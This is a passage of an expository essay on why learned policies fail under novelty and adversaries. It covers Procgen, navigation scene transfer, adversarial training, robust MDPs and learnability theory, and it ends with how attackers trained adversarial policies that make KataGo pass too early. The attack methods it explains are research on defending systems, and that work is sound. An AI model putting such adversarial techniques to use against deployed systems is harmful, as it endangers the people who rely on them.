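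The map in a new zoo contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot can't read it reliably, so part of the map might as well be covered. Ghosh and colleagues express this with two standard models of decision-making. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the agent observes everything relevant about its current state, while in a partially observable MDP (POMDP), some of it is hidden. They show that an agent with limited training faces a POMDP even when the underlying problem is an MDP. They call this an epistemic POMDP because the partial observability comes from the agent's own ignorance.

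The game includes every world consistent with the training experience, weighted by its probability. Each episode takes place in one world drawn at random using those weights, and the agent isn't told which. If the starting probabilities are right, the agent's expected performance in a new place equals its performance in this game. The best policy for the game hedges between possible worlds, so it can include looking through windows even though that isn't the best choice in any single world.

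Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of clothing. An agent had to name the item in a picture, lost a point for each wrong answer, and could keep guessing until it was right. When an agent trained by a standard method guessed wrong on a new picture, it kept repeating the same guess. This habit had not lowered its score in training, because its first guesses there were right. Two variants matched its training score but did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other tried the labels in order of confidence.

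The new pictures came from the same distribution as the training pictures, so a corpus too small to determine what the agent should do is enough to cause this weakness, even without a distribution shift. A delivery policy trained in forty towns could have learned to trust its reading of road signs without learning to slow down and look when a street doesn't match its expectations. Ghosh and colleagues reduced the problem by training several policies on different parts of the experience and combining them, which improved results on several games in the Procgen benchmark.

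### How much variety is enough

Procgen (2019) is a set of 16 simple video games with a program that can generate almost unlimited levels. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps per set, then tested them on new levels from the same program. They believed that more than 99 percent of the levels were solvable, so impossible levels can't explain many failures.

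Agents trained on small sets of levels nearly always did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set passed a certain size, adding more levels also raised scores on the training levels, presumably because skills learned on one level helped with others. Larger networks also generalised better.

In another test, the agents always played the levels in the same order and had to finish each one to reach the next. Most became competent at the first several levels. But when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general, so good performance in training was not evidence of skill.

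The figure of 10,000 is specific to those games and that generation of agents, so nobody can convert it into a number of towns or roads. But the experiment varied only the number of levels, not the amount of practice, so it is good evidence that variety itself helps.

### Recoloured rooms and unfamiliar obstacles

Two studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how well navigation policies cope with new scenes. In *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal using one colour camera, its own speed and the goal's position. They compared twelve training methods. In ten of them, the robot learned to steer in a single scene, a photo studio, with a vision network that was already fully trained. Success rates in the training scenes ranged from 76 to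 93 percent.

The researchers then replaced the floor and background with two uniform colours. They left the shape of the scene unchanged, including the obstacles, so the right actions were the same as before. They report that the eleven methods other than their own lost 35 to 55 percent, but their detailed results vary more. Eight methods lost between 31 and 56 percentage points, and three fell to zero or nearly zero. The policies had come to depend on colours that were irrelevant to the task.

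The researchers' own method fell from 83.8 percent to 82.6 percent. It used pairs of images that showed the same arrangement of objects in different-looking scenes, and trained the vision network to represent both images in nearly the same way. Laser distance measurements, which the robot had only during this training, showed how similar any two views were in shape. Some of the training scenes had no floor or background, which may have helped with the recolouring. But five of the other methods also used the researchers' own images, and the best of those reached only 45 percent.

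In seven unfamiliar indoor and outdoor scenes, the method succeeded 77.7 percent of the time on plain floors and 49.4 percent on textured ones, which had never appeared in training. Domain randomisation, which varies the training scenes at random, lowered its average success rate because the variations included no textured floors. In ten trials with a real robot, the method succeeded 60 percent of the time indoors and 40 percent outdoors, where the robot hit several things, including a small square kerb.

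In *Beyond Imitation*, Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned NavDP, a diffusion policy already trained on many simulated scenes. They used reinforcement learning in nine simulated homes, changing only 6.8 percent of the policy's parameters and penalising plans that came too close to obstacles. They then tested both versions on 1,010 tasks in ten scenes densely filled with cylinders and cubes, with no furniture. The original policy succeeded on 88.1 percent of the tasks and the fine-tuned one on 90.1 percent.

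Both did much worse in ordinary homes.

| Test scenes | Original policy | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ten scenes of cylinders and cubes | 88.1% | 90.1% |
| Nine homes used for fine-tuning | 60.1% | 68.7% |
| Eleven other homes | 52.0% | 58.7% |

Novelty can't explain most of this pattern. The cylinders and cubes looked less like a home than the other homes did, yet they gave the best results. Glass walls, cabinet legs and narrow gaps between chairs seem harder to get past whether or not the policy has encountered them before. The original policy, which was not fine-tuned in any of the homes, also did better in the nine homes used for fine-tuning than in the other eleven, so those nine are probably easier.

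The share of the improvement that carried over to new homes is a fairer measure of the effect of novelty. Fine-tuning added 8.6 percentage points in the homes where it took place and 6.7 in the others, so more than three-quarters of the benefit carried over. On a real four-legged robot, in a corridor and an office where the researchers moved the obstacles between trials, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 14 of 20 trials and the original in 10, but that difference is too small to show much on its own.

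Breadth of training probably explains the contrast between the two studies. *NavDP* (Cai, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trained its policy on 363 kilometres of simulated travel through 1,244 scenes, varying the textures of walls, floors and doors, the lighting, and the height and angle of the camera. With so many different floors, relying on the colour of any one of them would have done little to improve the policy's performance in training. This explanation fits the Procgen results.

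The papers don't prove it, though. NavDP uses a depth camera as well as a colour one, and painting a floor doesn't change the distance that the depth camera measures. One study changed the colours of the scenes, the other changed the obstacles, and neither tested both. Sheng and colleagues also used a version of NavDP with a different design from the one Cai and colleagues describe, so its training data may have been different too.

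Visual variety alone may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm to pick up objects and put them down. Trained only on human demonstrations, it succeeded 71.9 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 visually altered versions of the demonstrations did not improve the success rate, which was 67.2 percent. The demonstration-only policy did much worse when the objects were new or the arm started from an unfamiliar position. In both cases, the success rate fell least for a policy that had also practised by reinforcement learning in simulation, perhaps because it had learned to recover from positions absent from the demonstrations.

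These studies tested changes in dynamics less, partly because engineers can design around them. NavDP plans a path as a series of points, and a separate controller follows it. Sheng and colleagues could move a policy from a wheeled robot to a four-legged one without retraining it because only the controller had to be designed for legs. This separation wouldn't help on ice if the policy planned a bend that no controller could follow.

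When a policy fails in a new but harmless place, a modest amount of data from that place can help a great deal. Cai and colleagues rebuilt a real environment in simulation and added examples from it to the training set, equal to 27 percent of their existing simulated data. They report that this improved success there by 30 percent without hurting performance elsewhere. One reason, according to Ben-David and colleagues' theory, is that the difference between the settings matters less as training puts more weight on examples from the new one, though too few examples make the result unreliable. The method requires the place to stay much the same while engineers record it, rebuild it and retrain the policy, which is true of most places.

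## What changes when an opponent chooses the conditions

Premise 3 moves from harmless novelty to an opponent who seeks out conditions the corpus doesn't cover. Engineers are best off when they know his perturbation set (all the changes he can choose from) before training starts. Then he can't surprise them, so any extra difficulty must come from his ability to choose among those changes.

### Average error and robust error

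The usual measure of a learned rule is its average error, the probability that it gets a randomly drawn case wrong. Robust error is the probability that an opponent can make it get a randomly drawn case wrong. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, define both for a classifier f, a case x with right answer y, and a perturbation set B(x) that holds every version of x the opponent can produce:

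average error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

robust error = P[ f(x′) ≠ y for at least one x′ in B(x) ]

Average error and robust error are both measured on randomly drawn cases, but for robust error an opponent then chooses which permitted change to make to each case. Suppose a classifier misreads 10 of 1,000 photographs of junctions and would misread another 300 if they were changed in some permitted way. Its average error is 1 percent and its robust error is 31 percent. An ordinary test on the same photographs would not reveal that the other 300 are vulnerable, because the harmful changes almost never occur by chance.

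An opponent can do the same with whole trips. The fleet with a missing mass of 0.0002 has a policy that fails on half of the trips with a new hazard, so new hazards cause failures on one trip in 10,000. If an opponent stages a new hazard on 10 percent of trips, exposure rises 500-fold, and these failures rise to one trip in 20.

Recording more trips helps much less when there is an opponent. Suppose the fleet keeps driving until the missing mass is down to 0.00002. Without an opponent, failures from new hazards fall to a tenth of their previous rate, but they stay at one trip in 20 if an opponent still knows a single hazard that the corpus lacks and can stage it. The extra driving helps only if it happens to include his hazard, or if the only hazards left to him are hard to find or expensive to stage.

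### How many more examples robustness takes

Schmidt and colleagues worked out how much more data a learner needs for low robust error in a very simple problem. Suppose a sensor returns d readings, and software must use them to decide whether a road is clear or blocked. On a clear road, each reading is a fixed value plus random noise that follows a bell curve. On a blocked road, the fixed values have the opposite sign. The software has to learn the fixed values from examples.

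One example can be enough for low average error. The software uses the readings from one clear road as weights, multiplies each new reading by its weight, and answers "clear" if the total is positive. If there are 10,000 readings, each with a fixed value of +1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, a single reading is nearly useless. But the total averages 10,000 in the right direction with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the answer is wrong in fewer than one case in 10,000.

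Now suppose an opponent shifts each reading by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise, in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. The weights have an average size of about 4.1, so the total moves by 10,000 × 0.25 × 4.1, or about 10,200. That cancels the signal, and the software gets about half of all cases wrong.

The weights come from one example, so they are mostly noise. This does little harm on ordinary cases, because the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the new readings and their effects largely cancel out in the total. But the opponent's shifts line up with the weights, so they all push the total the same way. Averaging several examples makes the weights less noisy, and three are enough here to bring robust error below 1 percent. With 100 million readings and a noise level of 50, one example still gives a low average error, but a robust error of 1 percent takes about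 120 examples.

For the general case, let ε be the largest shift that the opponent can apply to a reading. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for suitable noise levels and small enough ε,

examples needed for 1 percent average error = 1

examples needed for 1 percent robust error ≤ c × ε²√d

where c is a constant. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, robust error stays close to one half. Once d is large, 100 times as many readings therefore require about ten times as many examples. The lower limit applies to every learning method, however much computation it uses.

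In the proof, the opponent has the same examples as the learner. He uses them to make the best possible estimate of the fixed values, then subtracts that estimate from every clear-road case and adds it to every blocked-road case. If the estimate is small enough for him to do this within his limit, he removes everything the examples revealed about the difference between clear and blocked roads, and no rule can then do better than a coin toss.

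This opponent makes the same change to every clear road and doesn't need to study the finished policy. Schmidt and colleagues point out that their lower limit therefore also applies when nobody tampers with individual cases and the fixed values shift by the same amount. A sensor that aged in exactly the wrong way would do as much damage. With 10,000 readings, that is extremely unlikely to happen by chance, but an opponent can cause it deliberately.

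### A problem in which the gap disappears

The extra data is not always necessary. In another model from the same paper, each reading is exactly +1 or −1 and matches the fixed pattern slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for low average error, but a rule that only adds up weighted readings still needs many more to resist an opponent. If the software first rounds each reading to the nearer of +1 and −1, any shift smaller than 1 disappears, and one example is enough for low robust error too.

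Rounding also helped on real images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Schmidt and colleagues found that networks needed far fewer examples to become robust when they used it. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

Engineers can sometimes use their knowledge of what a genuine reading can look like in place of data. This works for a switch that reports a gate as open or closed, but not for a camera pointed at a gravel track. Rounding an altered reading to +1 or −1 also depends on how far the opponent can shift it, because a shift of more than 1 can turn a +1 into a −1.

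*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers, also concludes that robust models need more examples, and that the number depends on how many features the data has and how they are distributed. It identifies two limits of this research: most of the theory uses very simple artificial data, and most of the experiments use only images.

### What a decade of work on images has achieved

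CIFAR-10 is the standard test of robustness against a known perturbation set. A classifier must identify which of ten things, such as a ship or a horse, a picture shows. The opponent may change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Engineers know this rule, but they can't train on everything it permits. A picture has 3,072 colour values, so the rule allows up to 17^3,072 versions of it.

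Most robust classifiers therefore use adversarial training, in which the software attacks its own classifier while it learns. It solves, approximately,

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters, S for the permitted changes and L for the size of the error. For each training picture, the software calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the error, moves all of them slightly in the harmful direction, and pulls back any that exceed the limit. It usually does this ten times, then adjusts the classifier to get the altered picture right. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, this makes a training step nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

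In 2018, the best published classifier correctly identified 47 percent of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures and about 87 percent of unaltered ones. Schmidt and colleagues found that a network of this kind resisted nearly all attacks on the pictures it had trained on but failed on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. By early 2024 the record was 71 percent, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 74. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28 percent for the best model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose CIFAR-10 entries date from 2018 to 2024. The newer tests used a stronger set of attacks than the 2018 test, so the real improvement is probably a little larger.

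Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million artificial pictures, 6,000 times the number in the original training set, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. From a series of smaller runs, they estimated how robustness grows with model size, the amount of data and the realism of the artificial pictures. They estimate that robustness levels off at about 90 percent, and that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

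That estimate extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude and assumes the same training methods. It is reasonable evidence that scale alone won't solve the problem, but it isn't a forecast. Methods still matter, since Bartoldson and colleagues themselves matched the previous record with 20 percent less computation by balancing model size against data.

In a small trial, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people get only about 90 percent of the attacked pictures right, because in about a tenth of them the attack has changed the image so much that the original label no longer fits. That leaves a gap of about 15 percentage points between the best classifier and people. If the permitted changes can turn a horse into something else, they give the opponent too much freedom, and the resulting errors are of little use for judging the classifier.

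Robust classifiers also do worse than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones, including some with the same or a similar design. The table gives averages for three of the four tests.

| Test and largest permitted change | Robust models | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost against ordinary models of similar design |
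|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8 out of 255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4 out of 255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

About half of the comparisons by network design are approximate, because nobody had published an ordinary result for exactly the same network. The pattern holds when Bunzel keeps only exact matches, with average losses ranging from 4 to 14 points. A delivery vehicle with a robust classifier would incur this loss on every trip, even when nobody attacks it.

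### The ditch that training never visits

A vehicle's own mistakes can take it into unfamiliar situations, and an opponent can push it into them deliberately. The standard model for this is the robust Markov decision process, which extends an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of alternative transition probabilities (the chances of reaching each next state). It scores a policy by its expected total reward under the worst of these alternatives.

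Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, a paper they revised in July 2026, define that set by a radius ρ. With ρ = 0.1, the opponent can shift up to 10 percentage points of probability from some next states to others, and he can do so separately for every state and action. This separation lets us calculate a policy's score backwards from the last step:

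worth of an action = reward now + lowest expected worth of the next state that the opponent can arrange

Their example has two states, which could be the road and a ditch for the delivery vehicle. A run starts on the road and lasts three steps. Each step earns 1 on the road and 0 in the ditch. In training, a vehicle on the road always stays there. A vehicle in the ditch can reverse or drive forward. One action gets it out with probability p = 0.9 and the other with probability q = 0.2, but the learner isn't told which is which.

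Let ρ = 0.1 and work backwards.

- At step 3, the road is worth 1 and the ditch 0.
- At step 2, the opponent sends a vehicle on the road into the ditch with probability 0.1, so the road is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. In the ditch he lowers the chance of escape by 0.1, so the ditch is worth 0.8 with the right action and 0.1 with the wrong one.
- At step 1, the road is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 2.79 if the policy knows the right action, and 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 2.72 if it has the wrong one.

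The wrong choice loses ρ(p − q) = 0.07 per run. A learner never sees the ditch in practice, even over a million runs, so it can only guess how to get out. Lu and colleagues prove that any learning method loses an average of at least 0.035 per run in at least one of the two possible arrangements, however long it trains. They call this the curse of support shift.

The loss is only about 2.5 percent of the total here, because the opponent is weak and the run is short. But more examples of the same kind never shrink it, whereas in the Gaussian problem they eventually produced a robust classifier. Reaching the ditch very rarely in training wouldn't help much either. If the chance of sliding off the road in training were 2⁻³⁰, the learner would need about a billion attempts to see the ditch once.

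Even if the learner knows the exact value of ρ and every alternative the opponent may choose, it still has to guess because it doesn't know about ditches. Ice that tips the vehicle off the road on a tenth of steps would expose the same gap, even without an opponent. Lu and colleagues present the model mainly as a way to handle differences between a simulator and the real world.

### Ways out of the ditch

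The problem becomes manageable if the learner can start from any state. In a simulator, engineers can put the vehicle in the ditch and try each action ten times. The better action would then fail to come out ahead only about once in 5,000 such comparisons. Lu and colleagues note that methods for learning this way already existed, and that a recorded corpus works as well if it covers the states the opponent can bring about. Engineers still have to think of including ditches, and the simulated ditch has to behave like a real one.

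Suppose instead that the ditch ends the mission, so a vehicle in it earns nothing whatever it does. The learner then has no need to know how to get out. More generally, Lu and colleagues require some state to be worth zero under the worst case, whatever the policy. The worst the opponent can do is then to divert probability to a worthless state, and the rest of the calculation involves only next states that occur in training. For this case they give a method that comes within a shortfall g of the best possible score after a number of runs proportional to

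min(H, 1/ρ) × H² × S × A / g²

apart from logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in a run, S the number of states and A the number of actions.

A stronger opponent reduces this number. For runs of 100 steps, the first factor is 100 without an opponent and 10 when ρ = 0.1, so the learner needs about a tenth as many runs. If the opponent can end the mission with probability 0.1 at every step, events more than about ten steps ahead hardly affect the score, so there is less to learn. Even the best policy can achieve little, because a vehicle facing that risk has only about a one in 38,000 chance of completing all 100 steps. The learner quickly finds a nearly optimal policy, but the mission will almost certainly fail anyway.

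Lu and colleagues extend the method to an opponent who chooses among B known actions and may change strategy after every run, provided the learner trains against this opponent and sees which actions were taken. Their limit on the learner's total shortfall over K runs scales with √(BK), so the limit on the average shortfall per run scales with √(B/K). Training against an opponent with 20 actions therefore takes at most about 20 times as many runs as training against an opponent with one.

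*Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies several learners at once and separates missing coverage from other sources of difficulty. In one example, the worst case leads to states that training doesn't reach, and the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of runs, so the average per run never improves. In another, training covers everything. The total shortfall must still grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of runs, but the average can fall to a tenth after 100 times as many runs. Training can still take many runs, because the minimum total shortfall also grows with the square root of the number of joint actions, and five vehicles with four actions each have 1,024 joint actions.

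### Separating hostility from missing coverage

In the missing-mass example, the opponent determines how often a hazard occurs, and the corpus determines how often the policy fails when it does. Suppose engineers add enough recordings of these hazards that the policy fails on only one in 1,000 trips where one occurs. These hazards then cause failures at the following rates.

| | Corpus lacks the hazards | Corpus covers the hazards |
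|---|---|---|
| Hazards arise by chance, on 0.02% of trips | 1 trip in 10,000 | 1 trip in 5 million |
| Opponent stages them on 10% of trips | 1 trip in 20 | 1 trip in 10,000 |

An attack multiplies the failure rate by 500 in both columns. With good coverage, a fleet under attack fails no more often than the original fleet did when it wasn't under attack. So if an opponent can only change how often known hazards occur, engineers can largely solve the problem with data.

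The lower right-hand figure assumes that the opponent stages the hazards in their ordinary form, but he would do better to stage the worst version he can. The best CIFAR-10 classifier still gets about a quarter of attacked pictures wrong, even though it was trained on attacks from the same set that the test permits. If the policy failed on a quarter of staged hazards, the figure would be one trip in 40, half the rate for a corpus that lacks those hazards. This part of the difficulty comes from hostility, because chance would almost never produce the worst version, and it remains even when the corpus covers the hazard. Training against the worst versions takes more data and computation, and it lowers accuracy somewhat in ordinary conditions.

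If an opponent forces a navigator trained only on roads into a ditch, the navigator loses because its training didn't cover ditches. A few training attempts in the ditch would fix this, but a million more runs on the road or a complete description of the opponent would not.

Premise 3 therefore holds even when engineers know the opponent's options, and it supports the conclusion that training for such an opponent is harder, but not that it is impossible. In the problems that no amount of data solved, either the data came from the wrong states or the opponent was strong enough to change the right answer.

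## Attacks that were not known during training, and opponents who adapt

Engineers who train a classifier for the CIFAR-10 test know beforehand that the opponent won't change any colour value by more than 8. Engineers who train a delivery vehicle to navigate have no such assurance about an opponent trying to put it in a ditch. According to premise 4, nobody can list his options in advance, and he goes on choosing after training ends. Either of these could cause trouble on its own, since he may use a trick that nobody thought of, or he may study the finished policy and find a new use for a known trick.

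### What a learner can find out about the attacks

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, asked whether software can learn to withstand a perturbation set without being given a description of it. The software still needs some information about the attacks, and they compared three possible sources.

A perfect attack oracle takes a rule and a training example, and either confirms that no permitted change makes the rule fail on that example or returns a change that does. The learner can consult it repeatedly before release. Nobody has such an oracle for a road, because someone would have to program the set of permitted changes into it, and even for simple sets, searching for a harmful change usually takes too much computation.

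Engineers are more likely to have a fixed, imperfect attacker, such as a piece of attack software, that sometimes misses harmful changes. Montasser and colleagues correct the rule after each successful attack until one version has survived enough attempts, then release that version. Their guarantee covers only later attacks by the same attacker, and a better attacker could do far more damage.

A live attacker attacks after the system is released and knows the learner's current rule. Each time an attack succeeds, the learner sees the altered case, finds out the right answer and updates the rule. The aim is to limit the total number of successful attacks. The operator of a delivery fleet would therefore have to notice every failure, work out what the vehicle should have done, and send out a correction before the next attack.

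### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

How much each source can achieve depends on H, the set of all rules that the software could learn. Suppose a delivery route crosses a ford, and the vehicle stalls only if the water is deeper than some unknown cut-off. A gauge gives the depth in whole millimetres from 1 to 1,023. H then contains 1,024 rules, because the cut-off may lie below all of these depths, above all of them, or between any two neighbours.

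The VC dimension of H is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. Some cut-offs label a single depth safe and others label it dangerous. No cut-off labels the deeper of two depths safe and the shallower one dangerous, so the VC dimension is 1.

A finite VC dimension means that enough random examples will give a rule with low average error. If depths are spread evenly over a metre, 100 recorded crossings leave an average gap of about 2 centimetres between the deepest success and the shallowest failure. The vehicle can go wrong only at depths inside that gap, so it does so on at most about one trip in 50.

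The Littlestone dimension is defined for a setting in which an opponent picks cases one at a time, and the learner answers each case before being told the right answer. It is the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on even the best learner, provided that some rule in H fits all the right answers.

Suppose the opponent controls a sluice upstream of the ford and first sets the depth to 512 millimetres. Whatever the vehicle's software predicts, the opposite may be true, because 512 of the 1,024 possible cut-offs make that depth safe and 512 make it dangerous. He then keeps choosing the middle of the range still in doubt, which halves the number of remaining cut-offs each round. After ten rounds, one cut-off remains and the software has made ten mistakes. If the software always predicts what the majority of the remaining cut-offs imply, each mistake removes at least half of them,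 so he can't force an eleventh and the Littlestone dimension is 10.

In reality the cut-off is fixed and doesn't depend on the software's predictions. But if a learning method doesn't use chance, someone could work out all its predictions in advance, and one of the 1,024 cut-offs would make all ten wrong. So no such method is guaranteed to make fewer than ten mistakes.

Doubling the precision of the gauge adds about one mistake. On a continuous scale the number of mistakes has no limit, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, while the VC dimension is still 1. A proof in *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) describes an opponent who halves the interval every round and picks the right answer by coin toss. Any learner is wrong half the time on average, for as long as the game lasts, even though some cut-off always fits everything seen so far.

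### What a perfect oracle can and can't teach

Montasser and colleagues proved that a learning algorithm with a perfect attack oracle can learn to withstand any unknown perturbation set exactly when its hypothesis class has finite Littlestone dimension.

If it is finite, a simple loop works. The software puts its current rule and each training example to the oracle. Whenever the oracle returns a harmful change, the software adds the altered case to its data and corrects the rule, then goes round again until the rule passes on every example. Each correction counts as a mistake in the Littlestone game, so the loop makes at most L corrections, where L is the Littlestone dimension. For the ford that is ten. If some rule in H withstands every permitted change, then

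examples needed ≤ c × (L + ln(1/δ)) / ε

is enough for a robust error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where c is a constant.

If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, H contains arbitrarily long sequences of cut-off rules. The proof builds a different perturbation set around each cut-off, and the learner can find out which set the opponent has only by consulting the oracle. With k cut-offs, it needs at least about ½ log₂ k consultations, so no fixed number is enough for every k. This holds even if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases perfectly, so in these constructions, recording more trips without attacks can't make up for not knowing the attacks.

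The right learning method limits a live attacker to at most L successful attacks in total. For the ford, no method can guarantee a maximum below about five. A fleet operator might accept five to ten stalled vehicles in order to learn where the cut-off is.

Montasser and colleagues note from their earlier work that a finite VC dimension is enough when engineers know the perturbation set. For cut-offs on a continuous scale, not knowing the opponent's options therefore turns a very easy problem into one that no learner can solve for every possible perturbation set.

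### Real opponents have less freedom

Neural networks also have infinite Littlestone dimension. According to *Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020), people often interpret such results as proof of impossibility. There are several reasons not to apply that interpretation directly to navigation, where it would establish the stronger conclusion.

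Computers store numbers with limited precision. A network with 100 million 16-bit parameters can represent at most 2^1,600,000,000 different rules, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 1.6 billion. This puts a finite limit on the number of successful attacks, but 1.6 billion is too many for the limit to be reassuring. A huge or infinite worst case is also a poor guide to how many attacks a particular opponent will manage.

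A better reason is that the opponent at the sluice needs unrealistic precision. If the range starts at one metre, he has to set the water level to within about a thousandth of a millimetre by the twentieth halving, which ripples would prevent. *Online Learning* (2011) proposed studying weaker opponents, whose choices are slightly disturbed by chance. In *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021) then proved that VC dimension again determines what is learnable against such opponents, even if they see everything the learner has done so far.

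They measure the disturbance by a number σ. No range of depths may get more than 1/σ times the probability it would have if all depths were equally likely. An opponent who can only hit a band one centimetre wide in a metre of water has σ = 0.01. For rules with VC dimension d, the number of extra mistakes in T rounds, compared with the best rule in H, is at most about

√(T × d × ln(T/(dσ))) + d × ln(T/(dσ))

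apart from constants and further logarithmic factors. For the ford, the formula gives about 390 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 4,300 in a million, so the rate drops from roughly 4 percent to 0.4 percent. Without the ripples, he could keep it at 50 percent for ever.

The result is less helpful for cameras. Choosing every pixel at random would almost never produce a picture of a road, so an opponent who shows the vehicle pictures of roads has a tiny σ, and the limit on mistakes becomes very large. Chance also protects only against attacks that need precision, and a false road edge may work just as well if it is ten centimetres further left.

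Engineers may also know the opponent's options only partly. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies this case. Suppose the opponent can repaint a road marking an unknown distance from its proper place. The possible perturbation sets are nested, because a larger distance allows everything a smaller one does. The software can find the largest distance at which some rule in H still gets every training example right, and use that rule. If some rule in H makes no errors at the opponent's true distance, the distance found is at least as large on those examples, so preparing for it covers the true one too. A finite VC dimension is then enough for robust learning, without any oracle.

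That assumption matters because, if no rule is perfect, a rule that prepares for larger shifts may make more errors on smaller ones, and the software can't determine from recordings alone which shifts to prepare for. Lechner and colleagues show that a perfect oracle solves this problem. It also helps when the opponent's options belong to one of several nested families, such as shifts, rotations and changes of brightness. The software trains one rule for each family and uses the oracle to choose among them. In both cases, finite VC dimension is again sufficient.

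These guarantees can still require a lot of data. In the basic result, the number of examples grows as d × 2^d, where d is the VC dimension. For d = 20, this is about 21 million, before accounting for the required accuracy. This is an upper limit, so better methods may need fewer examples.

Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem that defeats a learner even with a perfect oracle. Suppose a sensor reading of −3 means "turn left" and a reading of 3 means "turn right". The opponent can raise the first reading by up to a and lower the second by up to b, and the learner doesn't know a or b. If a + b = 6, only one cut-off separates the two ranges, and any other cut-off fails on half of all cases. The oracle shows whether a guess is too high or too low, so the learner can get as close as it likes to the right cut-off but can't be sure of reaching it.

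The construction works only if there is no gap between the two ranges. If there is a gap of 0.01, a learner that keeps halving the interval lands in it after at most nine wrong guesses. Real vehicles usually have some margin of this kind, because a road with only one exact safe position would be too dangerous to drive.

The theorem of Montasser and colleagues therefore rules out a method that works against every conceivable perturbation set, but not methods for the sets that opponents can actually produce. To build those methods, engineers have to know roughly what kind of attack to expect.

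### When the attack is of another kind

Training a fleet to handle repainted road markings at any distance doesn't prepare it for a projector that casts the image of a pedestrian onto the road. Experiments are needed to show whether robustness to one kind of attack carries over to another, and most of the early ones used pictures.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an opinion article from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, lists several ways to attack a classifier apart from changing every pixel slightly. An attacker can rotate the picture, add a patch, change a single pixel, or search real photographs for one that the classifier gets wrong. The article cites 2019 work by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, who found trade-offs between robustness to different kinds of small pixel changes and robustness to spatial changes. The article also reports that, as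 of 2023, there was no effective defence against unrestricted changes outside toy problems.

Daniel Kang and colleagues also studied robustness to several kinds of attack in 2019. In principle, the oracle approach extends easily to this problem because, as Montasser and colleagues point out, engineers can build one oracle for each kind of attack and consult them in turn. But someone has to think of each kind, and where there is a trade-off, training against a new kind may weaken the defence against an old one.

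Robustness to one kind of attack may still carry over to another. For example, a vehicle that compares its camera with a laser scanner might be hard to fool with either paint or projectors. But because of the trade-offs, engineers can't assume that a good result against one kind of attack will hold for the next.

### The defeat of superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each captures groups of the other's stones by surrounding them. The rules determine every move an opponent can make, so the first half of premise 4 doesn't apply. Any difficulty must come from an opponent who chooses a strategy after training ends.

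In a 2020 study, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained software to beat a finished policy by making it perform badly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) recounts that the study used contests between simulated humanoids, and that an attacker could often win by causing small changes in its victim's movements. Those victims were less capable than people, however, so their weakness might have been due to low skill.

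Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It chooses moves by combining a neural network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more positions.

The researchers trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker had no access to KataGo's parameters, but it could run KataGo's network on any position and used it to predict replies when looking ahead. It started with random parameters and learned only from its own moves. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program and learn little, so the researchers started with an early version of KataGo, moved on to later ones, and finally let KataGo search more positions.

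Training the first successful attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go.

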